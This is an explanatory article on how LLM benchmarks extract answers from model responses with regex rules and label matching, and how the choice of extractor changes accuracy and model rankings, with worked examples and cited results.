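# Automatic answer extraction in LLM benchmarks and the errors it adds to scores

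## How a written response becomes a benchmark score

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key, to measure what these models can do. The model answers every question, a program compares the answers with the key, and the share of correct answers is the model's score. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and public leaderboards use them to rank models.

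Comparing a language model's answer with an answer key is hard because the model writes text, and the same answer can appear as "72", as "72 clips", or as a paragraph that ends "so she sold seventy-two in all". Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, which draws on their years of maintaining a popular evaluation library. An idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for judging whether two wordings mean the same thing are the models being tested. Many benchmarks avoid the problem by asking only questions with one short correct answer, such as a label, a letter or a number. A small program, called the extractor or parser, then finds the model's answer in the response (the full text the model writes for one question). The program may be just a few search patterns.

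### From question to accuracy

A model might be asked whether the sentiment of a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. It might also be told that Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and asked for the total. The second question comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021).

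The benchmark puts each question into a prompt template, whose wording and layout stay the same from question to question. A sentiment template in *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) describes the model as an expert sentiment analyst, names the two allowed categories, gives the sentence and ends with "Answer:", so the model's continuation should begin with the label. For the clips, a template modeled on *PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about changing systems, requires the last line to contain "Final Answer:" and an integer. A fixed word or sign that comes just before the place where the extractor expects the answer is called a marker.

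The table follows both questions to the end. The review sentence and the two responses are invented.

| Step | Sentiment question | Arithmetic question |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "A warm, funny film that earns its tears." Positive or negative? | 48 clips in April, half as many in May. How many in total? |
| Prompt template | Names the two categories, ends in "Answer:" | Asks for a last line starting "Final Answer:" |
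| Response | "Positive, since the writer clearly enjoyed it." | "In May she sold 48 / 2 = 24. Together that makes 48 + 24 = 72. Final Answer: 72 clips" |
| Extracted text | "Positive" | "72" |
| Matched label or value | positive | 72 |
| Reference answer | positive | 72 |
| Result | right | right |

Extraction takes a piece of text from the response, and label matching, a separate step, decides which allowed answer that text stands for. The parser in *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark on cultural norms, does both in one rule. It takes the word after "Label:" and converts it to one of two permitted labels, UNIVERSAL or SPECIFIC. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, draws the whole process as prompt, generated text, extractor, normalised answer, score. Normalising an answer removes differences that should not affect the score, such as capital letters or a dollar sign.

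The last comparison is usually an exact match, and the working above the final answer does not affect the score. A response that reaches 72 through faulty reasoning therefore scores the same as one that reasons properly, whichever extractor is used. Cobbe and colleagues noticed that some solutions reach the right number through flawed steps.

An extractor cannot correct a wrong answer key. Of the three sample problems that Cobbe and colleagues print, one has a wrong reference answer. Tina has 36 sodas; three people drink three each, two drink four each and one drinks five, for a total of 22, which leaves 14. The printed solution adds an extra 3 to the total and arrives at 11, so a model that answers 14 would be marked wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 percent of problems have errors that break them.

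Accuracy is the share of the benchmark's questions whose extracted answer equals the reference. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, write it as

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f,s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[s(t_i)=a_i\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $t_i$ is the response of model $f$ to question $i$, $s$ is the extractor and $a_i$ is the reference answer. The bracket equals 1 when the extracted answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. If the extractor finds nothing, $s(t_i)$ is empty and the question counts as wrong.

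In this formula, accuracy depends on both the model and the extractor $s$. Changing only $s$ can change the accuracy of the same responses: Verma scored one saved set of GSM8K responses with different extractors and got accuracies from 54.59 to 90.37 percent. The statement "the model scored 90 percent on GSM8K" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't identify the extractor.

### Comparing probabilities or searching the text

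Evaluators can also get an answer from a model without having it write a response. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After the "Answer:" in the film review prompt, it might give "positive" a probability of 0.62 and "negative" 0.21, with the rest spread over other tokens. The evaluator compares the two labels' probabilities and records "positive".

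An option several tokens long needs the product of its tokens' probabilities, and software adds logarithms instead of multiplying. For a prompt $x$ and an option $y$ made of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_m$,

$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(y_j\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer. Each term in the sum is zero or negative, so longer options tend to score lower just because they are longer. A common remedy is to divide the total by the number of tokens. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of advanced mathematics questions with three options each, uses this method.

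Probability scoring always returns one of the allowed options, so there are no unreadable responses. Biderman and colleagues recommend it for small models and for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions and may be able to identify an answer but not give it in the requested format. However, the evaluator has to score the right position in the text. Verma scored the first position after a chat template, the formatting that conversational models expect around a message. The model got 21.1 percent on a sample of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with four options, where guessing would get 25 percent. The same model got between 75 and 77 percent on the same questions in three other set-ups.

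The choice of method matters much less when the position fits the prompt. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) compared labels taken from written text with labels scored by token probabilities, using eleven models, five classification datasets and no written reasoning. The two methods rarely showed a statistically significant difference in accuracy. Replacing the full labels with single-token stand-ins, however, lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average.

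Searching the response for its final answer became the usual method, mainly because models do better when they work through a problem in writing first. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to answer GSM8K questions without intermediate steps, its accuracy fell from 20.6 to 5.2 percent. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports that just adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on the same benchmark from 10.4 to 40.7 percent.

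Simple probability scoring does not work when the model reasons in writing before it answers. The probabilities right after the prompt are computed before any reasoning, and nobody can predict at which token the reasoning will end and the answer begin. The clips question adds a further problem because it has no list of options to rank. Kojima and colleagues handled this by prompting the model twice. The second prompt included the model's own reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model then continued. They still needed a rule to extract the answer from the continuation. For example, their rule took 375 from "probably 375 and 376".

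The other cause is that many companies sell access to a model through an interface that returns text and withholds or restricts the probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* ranks options by probability for models whose weights anyone can download, but uses generated text for closed ones. Its comparisons between open and closed models therefore partly reflect the difference between the two scoring methods.

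The typical evaluator now lets the model write its response, then searches the text with a regular expression (regex), a pattern that a program can match. For the clips question, the pattern might be the words "Final Answer:", then any spaces, then digits. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, describes regex scoring as typical for GPQA-Diamond, a widely cited set of 198 hard science questions.

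### Missed correct answers and false credit

An extraction pattern can fail in two ways. One is a missed correct answer. Suppose the model correctly answers the clips question with "24 in May, so Natalia sold 72 clips altogether." The extractor searches for "Final Answer:" and doesn't find it, so the question counts as wrong.

Suppose a review reads "Two hours I will never get back" and the reference answer is negative. The model responds, "It sounds negative, but the writer is joking, so positive." The model has chosen the wrong label, but an extractor that takes the first label word in the response picks up "negative", which matches the reference, so the model gains a point as false credit.

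False credit is more likely when there are few allowed answers. With only two labels, a word extracted by accident has a fair chance of matching the reference, whereas a stray number from the middle of a calculation seldom equals the final result. False credit raises measured accuracy and missed correct answers lower it, so the two errors can partly cancel. A score close to the true accuracy therefore does not prove that the extractor works, and correcting the score requires estimates of both error rates.

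Both definitions assume that a response has an answer for the extractor to get right or wrong, which is usually true. Molfese and colleagues had four people mark the intended answer in multiple-choice responses, and on the 200 that all four marked, their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 98.5, where 100 is perfect. But some responses contradict themselves. When asked on which continent most Venus figurines were found, one model argued for Europe, the correct answer, but closed with "Answer: B. Africa". A regex extracts B, while the annotators were instructed to mark such contradictions as having no valid answer. The model gets no point either way, though a reader who trusts the reasoning over the last line might say that it knew the answer. If the model had argued for Africa and closed with Europe, the regex would have awarded a point that the annotators would have withheld.

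### Temperature, repeated runs and small gaps

The same model can give different responses to the same prompt, because software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ it becomes

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

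If a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 and "negative" 0.2, it writes "negative" one time in five at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become about 0.94 and 0.06, and at 2 they become about 0.67 and 0.33. In the limit as the temperature approaches 0, the model always picks the most likely token, which practitioners call greedy decoding. Even then the text can differ between machines, as Verma found, because hardware and software details affect the calculation.

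Evaluators use different settings for the same benchmark. Epoch AI looked at four public code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond and found default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and four different prompt templates.

When the temperature is above 0, the score from a single run (one complete pass over the questions) depends partly on chance. Evaluators therefore average the scores from several runs. Epoch AI says 8 to 32 runs are typical for benchmarks like GPQA-Diamond. Biderman and colleagues reprint two plots of the same models on GPQA, one from a single run and one showing the uncertainty from ten runs, and the two lead to very different conclusions about which model is ahead. Averaging reduces this random variation but doesn't correct extraction errors, because a pattern that doesn't recognize "seventy-two" will miss it in every run.

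These details matter because neighbouring models on a leaderboard often differ by only a point or two. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a point. Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one open model on this benchmark and got averages from 74 to 80 percent, a spread that was not statistically significant with so few questions. This fits a rough calculation in which a model with a true accuracy of 77 percent has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.77\times0.23/198}$, or about 3 points, from the choice of questions. For a model with 90 percent accuracy on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, the standard error is about 0.8 points.

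Adding questions reduces the uncertainty due to chance but not extraction error, because an extractor that misreads 3 percent of responses will misread about 3 percent on a benchmark ten times as long. On a large benchmark, the extractor can therefore affect the score more than chance does. Scores from the three MMLU set-ups that worked properly for Verma still differed by 2 points, enough to reorder models whose scores are one or two points apart.

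The ranking would stay the same if the extractor misread every model at the same rates. But models phrase their answers differently, and Biderman and colleagues warn that a regex built around one format can favour the models that use it. Suppose model A answers 910 of 1,000 questions correctly but phrases 30 of those answers in a way the regex misses, while model B answers 890 correctly, all in the expected format. If the extractor marks no wrong answers as correct, the leaderboard shows 88 percent for A and 89 percent for B.

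## Marker words, search rules and fallbacks

An extraction rule often fits on one line. For a multiple-choice question whose prompt template asks for "Answer:" and a letter, the regex might be

`Answer:\s*([A-D])\b`

Software searches the response from left to right until it reaches a place where the whole pattern fits. The marker `Answer:` matches only those exact characters. `\s*` allows any number of spaces or line breaks after it, including none. `[A-D]` matches one capital letter from A to D, and the round brackets mark the part the software returns. The final `\b` means the word must end there. Without it, "Answer: Both B and D look possible" would count as a B, because "Both" starts with that letter.

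Evaluators use many markers, and each has a weakness. "Answer:" is an ordinary word that can appear in the middle of the reasoning. Reference solutions in GSM8K end with four hash signs and the result, as in "#### 72", and many evaluators search model responses for the same marker. "####" rarely appears by accident, but it also starts a small heading in Markdown, the formatting code that chat models use. If a response puts its steps under headings such as "#### 1. Sales in April", a rule that takes the first number after the hashes returns 1.

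On mathematics questions, models often put the result in `\boxed{}`, a command that draws a frame in the typesetting language LaTeX. Boxes can contain further braces, so the extractor has to count opening and closing braces. A pattern that stops at the first closing brace would return only `\frac{1` from `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, also observed unexpected boxes in answers to multiple-choice questions, sometimes containing the wording of the option instead of its letter. Converting that wording back into a letter requires label matching.

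### One response under four rules

Take a physics question with four options and this invented response:

"Answer: B looks tempting, but it ignores friction. **Answer:** C. Option A is ruled out."

The asterisks are Markdown for bold type. Any reader would say that the model chose C. Only one of these four reasonable rules agrees.

| Rule | Pattern | Match used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict marker | `Answer: ([A-D])\b` | last | B |
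| First marker, bold allowed | `Answer:\**\s*([A-D])\b` | first | B |
| Last capital letter | `\b([A-D])\b` | last | A |
| Last marker, bold allowed | `Answer:\**\s*([A-D])\b` | last | C |

The strict rule takes the last match but still returns B, because it finds only one match. The second "Answer:" has two asterisks between the colon and the space, which the strict pattern doesn't allow. The second and fourth rules share a pattern that allows any number of asterisks (`\**`), and they differ only in which match they use. The last-capital-letter rule needs no marker, so it returns the option that the model mentioned in passing at the end.

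If the reference answer is C, three of the rules mark a correct answer wrong. If it is B, the first two mark a wrong answer correct.

Whether the first or the last match is better depends on where the template puts the answer. *ScopeBench* asks for a "Label:" line followed by a short justification, so the first match is the natural choice because the justification may mention the other label. When the model reasons first, it may revise its answer along the way, so the last match is safer. Jo and colleagues' rules take the last match for this reason. The last match can be wrong when the model adds a remark after its answer.

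Another *ScopeBench* task has six options, and its parser doesn't look for a marker word. It takes the first standalone letter from A to F, which works if the model writes a single letter, as the template requires. If the model writes "A close reading points to E", the parser returns A because the article "A" also matches the rule.

Small details of a pattern can matter as much as the choice of marker. One of the rules that Jo and colleagues tested is a strict rule adapted from lm-evaluation-harness, the library that Biderman and colleagues maintain. One branch of it, as they print it, is

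`(?<=The answer is )(.*)(?=.)`

The first bracket requires the phrase "The answer is " just before the match. The middle one matches as much of the rest of the line as it can, and the last one requires one more character after the match. This can be any character, because the dot is not escaped as `\.`, which would match only a full stop. The rule correctly returns "C" from "The answer is C." It returns an empty string from "The answer is C", with no full stop, because the letter itself has to serve as the extra character. For "The answer is C, since friction slows the block." it returns everything after the phrase except the final full stop. All three responses give the same answer, but a plain comparison with "C" would accept only the first.

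### What the extractor does when the marker is missing

Most extractors have a fallback for responses in which the main rule finds nothing. *ScopeBench*'s fallback for scope labels is to search the whole response for the two label words. This works for "I would call this norm universal." It is less reliable for "This is not universal, it is specific to Japan", which contains both words.

*ScopeBench* also parsed all the saved responses again with looser patterns, which allowed for labels in bold or code formatting, reasoning blocks before the answer, and single-word responses. Allowing single-word responses fixed a serious error. In one task, a second model, GPT-5.5, graded each response as Appropriate, Evasive or Harmful, and its prompt demanded exactly one word. The original parser accepted the word only inside a longer structured text, so it failed on 1,166 verdicts that followed this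 instruction. All of these verdicts graded responses from Claude Haiku 4.5, and they covered a fifth of its responses in that task. After the fix, its evasion rate was 19.78 percent, while none of the other twenty models exceeded 0.9 percent.

On the other three tasks, the looser patterns recovered labels from 466 of the same model's 1,075 unreadable responses. It's less clear how accurate those labels are, because Haiku often refused these tasks and a loose pattern can also match a label word in a refusal.

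*Pixtral 12B* (Agrawal, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) includes an early attempt to measure how lenient scoring rules affect scores. In it, the French company Mistral AI presented a model that accepts images as well as text and compared it with rivals. Mistral instructed every model to finish with "Final Answer:" and the answer, then scored the same responses under a baseline rule, which required exactly that ending, and three looser levels. Level 1 also accepted "Answer:". Level 2 also removed bold type and similar formatting. Level 3 counted a response as right if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it. Accuracy on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, was as follows, in percent:

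| Rule | Llama-3.2 11B | Llama-3.2 90B | Qwen2-VL 7B | Pixtral 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.8 | 33.8 | 41.2 | 81.8 |
| Level 1 | 20.4 | 33.9 | 73.8 | 81.9 |
| Level 2 | 29.9 | 35.6 | 73.8 | 81.9 |
| Level 3 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 77.5 | 82.0 |

The gap between the best and worst models is 67 points under the baseline rule and 4.5 points under Level 3. Accepting "Answer:" without "Final" raised Qwen2-VL's score by 32.6 points and barely changed Llama-3.2 90B's.

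Level 3 gives false credit, and Agrawal and colleagues offer it only as an upper bound. For example, a response of "6000" would pass when the reference is 6. But most of the last increase is probably real. Level 3 added only 0.1 points for Pixtral, although about 18 percent of Pixtral's responses were wrong and could have gained credit by accident. Llama's developers also published ChartQA scores of 83.4 and 85.5 percent for the two models, slightly above the Level 3 figures.

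Agrawal and colleagues blame the low baseline scores on models that fail to follow instructions. That is fair if the aim is to find a model whose output other software can process. But a reader who sees 14.8 percent on a chart benchmark will conclude that the model can't read charts, when it mostly can. The company's own model was also the only one that lost nothing under the strict rule.

The more recent *SEPAL* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reads answers from teams of models that vote on each question. Its extractor first deletes the model's thinking, the long text that reasoning models write before their visible response. It then tries three groups of patterns for an option letter, in order: explicit final-answer markers, claims near the end of the response, and weaker patterns near the end. It uses the last match from the first group that has any. If no group matches, the response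 counts as unreadable. In the friction example, if the patterns allow for bold, the extractor returns C, because the two "Answer:" markers take priority over the stray "Option A" and the second marker comes last.

Ren and colleagues also wrote tests for the opposite error, for example to check that a "yes" or "no" inside an explanation does not count as the answer. During development they found that their yes/no rule was too narrow and missed forms like "A: Yes". They corrected it and rescored every affected response from the saved text, without querying the models again. Each results file records which version of the parser produced it. On average, the extractor got a valid answer from 99.93 percent of responses. That figure measures how often it returned something usable, which can differ greatly from how often it returned the answer the model meant.

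### Three rules on the same GSM8K responses

The range of 54.59 to 90.37 percent mentioned earlier comes from a test by Verma. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters, answered each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions once, with greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens per response. Verma then scored the same responses with three extractors, so only the extraction rule differed.

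| Rule | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Loose phrase rule, then last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The "####" rule accepted a number only directly after the marker. Some responses continued past the marker and gave the final value later, so the rule missed it. The last-number rule found enough of these values to get 33 more questions right overall. The two rules may have disagreed on more than 33 responses, since each could be right where the other was wrong.

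The loose rule looked first for "answer is" or "final answer", then for an equals sign followed by a number at the end of a line, and used the last number only if those searches found nothing. The equals sign caused errors because it appears throughout a worked solution. Suppose the solution to the clips question has "48 / 2 = 24" on one line and "48 + 24 = 72" on the next. A rule that accepts the first match returns 24, the sales for May, instead of the total, 72.

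The loose rule scored 36 points lower than the last-number rule, the best of the three, even though it used that rule as its fallback. A fallback runs only when the earlier patterns match nothing, so a wrong match keeps it from running. The two rules gave the same result whenever the earlier patterns matched nothing, so the whole difference of 472 correct answers comes from responses where an earlier pattern matched. In at least 472 responses, more than a third of the benchmark, an earlier pattern returned a wrong number while the last number was right. Checking the share of readable responses would not have revealed the problem, because nearly every response to an arithmetic question contains some number.

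Verma warns against concluding that the last number is always the best choice. The rule depends on the model stopping once it has given its result. If the model adds a closing remark such as "that is 24 more than in April", the rule picks the wrong number. It also fails when the token limit cuts off a response, since the last number is then usually an intermediate result. The test has no human labels, so none of the three scores is known to be the true accuracy.

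In a different experiment in the same book, with the same model, benchmark and token limit, Verma reports a "strict" accuracy of 92.04 percent, higher than all three scores in the table. Verma also uses the word "strict" for the "####" rule, which got 87.87 percent, and neither chapter explains the difference of about 4 points. A report needs to include the pattern itself, because a name like "strict" or "flexible" is not enough to repeat a measurement.

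### Five rules on five reasoning models

Verma's test covers one model, so it can't show whether a rule treats different models differently. Jo and colleagues examined this with five open reasoning models on MMLU. Three came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 32, 14 and 8 billion parameters. The other two were DeepSeek models with 8 billion parameters each, one built on Llama and one on Qwen3, here called R1-Llama and R1-Qwen3. All ran at temperature 0.6 with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

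The five rules were these:

- strict-match, which requires set phrases such as "The answer is".
- flexible-extract, which takes an option letter in round brackets, such as "(C)", near the end.
- instructed-format, which adds a sentence to the prompt asking for the letter in an answer field and then reads that field.
- answer-is-correct, a widened strict rule that also accepts wordings like "C is the answer".
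- last-extract, which takes the last single capital letter from A to D.

Four of these rules differ only in how they extract the answer from a response. Instructed-format also changes the question the model receives, so its scores reflect the effects of both the prompt and the extractor.

The ranking of the three Qwen3 models depended on the extraction rule. From best to worst, the order was 8B, 32B, 14B with strict-match; 8B, 14B, 32B with flexible-extract; and 14B, 32B, 8B with answer-is-correct. The 14B model also came first with last-extract. The largest model did not come first with any of these rules. Instructed-format, which follows the advice of Qwen's developers, did not give the Qwen models especially good scores and worked particularly badly for R1-Llama.

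No single rule was best for every model. Answer-is-correct gave the highest scores for the two larger Qwen3 models and R1-Qwen3, last-extract for Qwen3-8B, and flexible-extract for R1-Llama. Tuning a rule on one model and applying it to the others gives the first model an advantage. Tuning a rule for each model separately avoids this, but then the scores don't come from one common procedure.

Jo and colleagues take the odd ranking as a sign of extraction error, since larger models in a family usually do better. This is plausible but relies on an expectation about the models. Their proposed remedy, in which the model restates its answer in a second short request, provides better evidence because it puts the three Qwen3 models in order of size. Their text and tables disagree about the two DeepSeek models. The text ranks R1-Llama above R1-Qwen3 under answer-is-correct, but the tables give R1-Qwen3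 77.6 percent with that rule and R1-Llama at most 64.8 percent with any rule.

One response from Qwen3-32B shows how five rules can give different results. The model ended with "the correct answer is:" and a box containing the text of the option, including the unit of measurement C.

- Strict-match found nothing.
- Answer-is-correct could not read the box and took a letter from the model's thinking instead.
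- Instructed-format returned the wording of the option.
- Last-extract returned the C of the unit.
- Flexible-extract found the right letter.

Deleting the thinking before the search, as Ren and colleagues do, would have stopped the second of these errors.

Another weakness of the last-extract pattern is that it requires a character that is neither a letter nor a digit on each side of the option letter. If a response ends "Option A is too slow, so the answer is C" with no full stop, nothing follows the C, and the rule returns A. When a question asks which statement is *not* correct, the model labels several options correct before giving its answer, and a rule that searches for phrases like "B is correct" can return one of those.

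The differences between the rules were much larger on GSM8K. Last-extract extracts only letters and GSM8K answers are numbers, so four rules remained. The table gives the accuracy percentages from Jo and colleagues.

| Model | strict-match | flexible-extract | instructed-format | answer-is-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.3 | 33.3 | 93.5 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.7 | 33.5 | 92.2 | 87.6 |
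| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 | 19.3 | 88.6 | 91.9 |
| R1-Llama | 0.0 | 69.2 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| R1-Qwen3 | 0.1 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 83.4 |

The strict-match column shows how rarely these models used the wording the rule expects, and it has almost nothing to do with their arithmetic. A score of 3 percent is low enough that readers would look for a mistake. The flexible-extract column is more likely to mislead because its scores look ordinary. R1-Qwen3 leads Qwen3-8B by 65.8 points under flexible-extract but trails it by 8.5 under answer-is-correct.

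Copying someone's extraction rules doesn't always reproduce their score. The independent tester Artificial Analysis published a score of 79.8 percent for Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more answer options. Jo and colleagues used the same extraction rules and got 63.0 percent. They suspect that the published score was higher partly because Artificial Analysis used more specific prompts. Their own limit of 4,096 tokens may also have contributed to the gap. The other rules they tried on these questions produced scores from 15.3 to 72.1 percent for the model.

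### When changing the rule made little difference

Some results hold when the extractor changes. *SpatialViz-Bench* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models that accept images on puzzles such as folding a cube or rotating a shape. Several open models did worse when the prompt told them to reason in writing before answering. Written reasoning gives an extractor more text to misread, so the drop might have come from extraction errors.

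Wang and colleagues therefore scored three of the models with two rules, one matching a letter in shortened text and one requiring the full answer format. The drop was between 5 and 10 points under both rules, and each model's drop differed by less than 1.2 points between them. For Kimi-VL, it was 8.47 points under one rule and 9.66 under the other.

This is good evidence that the drop doesn't depend on one badly written pattern. Wang and colleagues go further and call the drop a genuine failure of reasoning, but the comparison can't fully establish that. If a model reasons at length and then names its choice in words that neither pattern covers, both rules mark the answer wrong, and their close agreement doesn't show how often that happened.

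## Matching the extracted text to a label

Most evaluators compare the extracted text with the reference answer using one of four kinds of rule.

Exact match requires the two strings to be identical. For the clips question, it accepts only "72" and rejects "72 clips" and "72.00".

Matching after normalisation applies the same clean-up function $g$ to the extracted text $e$ and the reference $a$, then tests whether

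$$g(e)=g(a)$$

A typical normalization function $g$ lower-cases the text and removes spaces, punctuation and currency signs. Each step removes information that sometimes matters. Lower-casing makes option "A" identical to the article "a". Deleting articles is harmless for "the Eiffel Tower" but deletes the whole answer when the answer is "A". Deleting full stops makes a response of 3.5 match a reference of 35.

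Substring match accepts the text if the reference appears anywhere in it. If the reference is "72", it accepts "72 clips" without any clean-up, but also "172" and "certainly not 72". Some evaluators limit it by length. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026), a study of models that search a document collection, allows a substring match only if the contained string has more than three characters. This stops "no" from matching inside "unknown".

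A mathematical equivalence check converts the extracted text and the label into numbers or expressions and tests whether they have the same value. It accepts "72.00" and "144/2". Someone still has to set a tolerance, which determines, for example, whether 0.33 counts as equal to 1/3. None of the four rules accepts "seventy-two" unless a programmer has added a list of number words.

### Hard cases for simple rules

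The examples in this table are invented. In the multiple-choice rows, option C is "friction".

| Extracted text | Reference | What a simple rule does | A safer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A lever, so C" | C | Takes the article "A" as option A | Accept a letter only after a marker or alone on its line |
| "female" | male | Finds "male" inside "female" and gives false credit | Match whole words |
| "not entailment" | entailment | Finds "entailment" and gives false credit | Test the longest label first |
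| "friction" | C | Compares a word with a letter and finds no match | Look the text up in the list of options |
| "B. friction" | C | Returns B and ignores the text | Decide in advance whether the letter, the text or neither counts |
| "B or C" | C | Returns B or C, depending on which match it takes | Accept a response only if it names one option |
| "2.00" | 2 | Finds the strings different | Compare the values |
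| "2,5" in a French response | 2.5 | Deletes the comma and returns 25 | Read numbers by the conventions of the language |

The problem in the second and third rows can invalidate a whole benchmark's scores. If the only labels are "male" and "female" and the rule is a substring match, a model that answers "female" to every question would score 100 percent, because both labels appear in its answer. The requirement of more than three characters doesn't prevent this, since "male" has four.

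Matching whole words can still give false credit when one label contains another. Benchmarks that ask whether one sentence follows from another often use the labels "entailment" and "not entailment", and the pattern `\bentailment\b` matches both. It doesn't match "not_entailment", because regex software treats an underscore as part of a word. A model that wrongly answers "not entailment" can therefore get credit if it writes a space but not if it writes an underscore. Testing for "not entailment" first, in all its spellings, avoids the problem.

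When a model answers with an option's text instead of its letter, the program can compare that text with the list of options. A substring search can match the wrong option when one contains another, as "static friction" contains "friction", so the program should first check every option for an exact match.

No rule is clearly right when the letter and the text disagree. Scoring the letter follows the prompt, which specified a letter. But if a model writes "B. friction" and friction is not option B, the text may be the intended answer and the letter a mistake. An extractor that checks both parts can also count the response as having no valid answer, as Molfese and colleagues told their annotators to do.

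*TRACE* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests models on live-streamed video, credits a multiple-choice response only when the parser recovers exactly one valid option. All other responses, including hedged answers that name several options, stay in the denominator and count as wrong, and the paper reports their share next to the accuracy. A rule that took the first option named would reward hedging, because a model that narrowed every question down to two options and named both would get about half of them right.

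Hedges may be too rare to matter much on some benchmarks. Of the 26,665 responses that Pagadala and colleagues sorted by outcome, 256, just under 1 percent, had no single answer, and some of those had no answer line at all. A response like "probably positive" is a separate case because it still names only one label.

### How much of the error arises in matching

To find out how much scoring error comes from each step, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, ran 36 open models on 15 benchmarks. The models had between 135 million and 70 billion parameters. The prompt told each one to finish with "Final answer:" and its answer, and a regex took the text after that marker. The comparison rule depended on the task:

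- Exact match for six multiple-choice benchmarks.
- Math-Verify, an equivalence checker from the company Hugging Face, for five mathematics benchmarks.
- ROUGE-L for four benchmarks whose answer is a phrase from a given passage. This measure counts the words that two texts share in the same order, and extra words lower it.

The true labels came from a large language model that was given the question, the reference and the response. Eleven people labelled 3,212 responses independently, and their labels agreed with the model's on 97.5 percent.

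The error in a score is the accuracy under the regex minus the accuracy under these labels. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues split it into a part from unreadable responses and a part that arises after the regex has returned some text. The second part, called "matching", also includes cases where the regex returned the wrong piece of text. The table gives some of their multiple-choice results in points, averaged over the six benchmarks.

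| Model | Unreadable responses | Matching | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −0.5 | −23.3 | −23.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.5 | −2.7 | −3.2 |
| Llama-3 70B | −1.1 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | −0.9 | −22.3 | −23.3 |
| Llama-3 1B | −2.6 | +1.7 | −0.9 |
| Gemma-3 27B | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

The regex extracted an answer from almost every Qwen3-32B response, but errors in matching those answers to labels still lowered the model's measured accuracy by 23.3 points. The loss ranged from 5.8 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, to 38.6 on GPQA. On average, the model dropped 17.6 places among the 36 models. The worst case was SmolLM-2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on the school science questions of ARC-Easy, where the regex found an answer in practically every response but measured accuracy was 79.2 points too low.

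The labelling model's error of two points in 100 is too small to explain losses of this size. But the losses depend on the regex rules that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues adapted from lm-evaluation-harness, and more tolerant rules might have lost much less. The paper prints two failed responses, neither to a multiple-choice question, so we can only guess at the cause of the Qwen loss. Answers like "C. friction", which would fail an exact match with "C", would fit the pattern of losses.

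The matching error can be positive because false credit belongs to it. Two published figures are enough to separate false credit from missed correct answers. Let $m$ be the share of missed correct answers and $f$ the share of false credit. The regex and the labels disagree on $m+f$ of the responses, and the error in the score is $f-m$. For Llama-3 1B on GPQA, the two disagree on 9.6 percent of responses and the score is 2.0 points too high, so

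$$f=\frac{9.6+2.0}{2}=5.8,\qquad m=\frac{9.6-2.0}{2}=3.8$$

The score is off by 2 points, although nearly 10 percent of the responses are scored incorrectly. Some of the 5.8 points may come from mistakes by the labelling model, which disagreed with people on 2.7 percent of GPQA responses. The same calculation for Qwen3-32B on GPQA gives almost 39 points lost to missed correct answers and about a quarter of a point gained from false credit.

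Adding a model just for responses where the regex finds no answer helps little. On multiple-choice questions, the regex alone agreed with the labels on 88.8 percent of responses. Agreement rose to 90.5 percent when a small trained model handled the responses where the regex found nothing, and to 97.7 percent when the same model judged every response.

On the passage questions, every model lost accuracy on every benchmark, mostly at the matching step. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute this to long answers that follow the required format, but too few of whose words appear in the short reference answer. Gemma-3 4B lost 30.8 points this way, more than Qwen3-32B lost on multiple choice, but it fell only 1.5 places in the ranking on average because competing models lost similar amounts.

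### Correct answers with something attached

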